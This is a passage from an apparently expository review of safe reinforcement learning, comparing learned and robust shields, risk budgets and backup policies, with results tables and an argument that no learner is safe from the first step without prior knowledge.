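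The shield allows an action if the learner can then keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Brorholt and colleagues compared this shield with one based on the true probabilities, and with unshielded Q-learning that received a penalty for each violation. They repeated each run 100 times. In one world, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. In another, it collects rewards near a gravity well.

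| World and method | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads, no shield | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Two roads, learned shield | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity well, no shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity well, learned shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity well, shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The penalty did not stop the unshielded learner from taking large risks, as with the cart whose penalty for falling was too small. The learned shield did, but near the gravity well the learner then earned less than half of the reward available at a similar level of risk. When the shield checked only 75 steps ahead instead of 100, the learner took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield.

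In a third finite world, an aircraft had to avoid another plane, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The 5% threshold does not limit the risk of a whole episode, because the shield does not count risks the learner has already taken and may have to fall back on the least bad action. Worst-case estimates also made unfamiliar states look dangerous, which kept the aircraft on a familiar but imperfect route.

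The learner was not safe during training, partly by design. In 5% of steps it chose at random from all actions, including those the shield would have blocked. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the learner eventually stopped exploring after the shield had found an acceptable route, and in two of the five worlds it missed better routes.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect the data before learning starts. They sample every action in every state of a simulator, build a robust MDP from the results and compute a shield for its worst case. The shield tracks a risk budget. Suppose the budget is 5% and an action leads to a risky corridor with a worst-case probability of 10%, and otherwise to complete safety. The learner may enter the corridor with a budget of 50%, because the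 expected budget is still 5%.

This budget accounts for repeated risks, which a fixed list of permitted actions cannot do. The shield also does not depend on the reward, so a learner could use it while maximising an exploration bonus. Moldovan and Abbeel's objection therefore applies to the robust Bellman equation alone, not to every use of robust MDPs. If the robust MDP contains the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit.

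In tests on video streaming, a grid world and Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed it when there were few samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the tests could reveal only large failures. In one version of Pacman, too few samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

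A shield can also protect a learner after training. Jin and colleagues first trained an agent in a gridworld using ordinary Dyna-Q, with a penalty of 50 for collisions and a random action in half of all steps. They then tested the shield in a world that differed from the training world. The results are therefore better evidence of how a shield copes with a changed world than of whether it makes learning safe from the start.

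Recent theory for learners without a simulator limits violations but does not rule them out. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* that total violations grow at most roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees zero violations with high probability, but only after an initial estimation phase in which violations can occur.

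### What each method had to know

The table compares the knowledge that each method needs before it starts.

| Method | Safe place to start | Transitions | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-based exploration (2012) | home state | follow from the terrain | probabilities of different terrains |
| Gaussian process (2016) | safe set | known | smoothness of the safety value, noise bound |
| Average of nearby measurements (2026) | safe set | known | limit on how fast safety changes, noise level |
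| Escape policy (2022) | known states | ambiguity set | limits on costs, a short way back |
| Learned shield (2026) | none | list of possible transitions | which states are unsafe |
| Robust shield (2026) | none | samples of every action | which states are unsafe, and possible transitions or their minimum probability |

The two shields don't need a safe starting state because their methods allow unsafe actions during data collection or use a simulator to collect the data. The minimum probability in the last row replaces a list of possible transitions. If that minimum is 1%, the roughly 300 accident-free trials calculated earlier are enough to rule out a fall with 95% confidence.

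According to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most shielding methods assume that the designer knows all the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

A backup policy is another common starting point. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains why learners with an expected-cost limit need one. A cautious learner considers only policies that are safe under pessimistic estimates, but early on there may be none, as in the Pacman test. It can follow a known safe policy until its estimates improve. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) adds that guarantees of zero violations with a safe fallback generally also assume that the violation at each step is bounded and that the fallback meets the constraints with a known margin.

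### Why an empty table is not enough

Without such knowledge, none of these methods is safe from the first step, and no other algorithm could be. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads permanently to a high-reward state and the other permanently to a low-reward state, and the learner does not know which is which.

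Swapping the names of the actions gives a second world with the same empty table. A learner that chooses the first action with probability q goes to hell with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, so the risk is at least 50% in at least one of them. Adding an action that does nothing would give the learner a safe fallback, but only if it knew in advance that this action was harmless.

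*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "traps" for states such as hell, and notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase, such as Q-learning, eventually enter every trap they encounter. It argues that only prior knowledge can overcome this problem, and that people often already have this knowledge, so the difficulty is passing it on to the algorithm.

One way to explore without reaching unsafe states is to let the learner ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability, even though the learner starts with no knowledge and nobody resets it. The helper supplies the missing knowledge during learning instead of beforehand, but the learner still has to decide when to ask. The regret bound in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* depends exponentially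 on the dimension of a metric space, so this approach also relies on a distance between situations.
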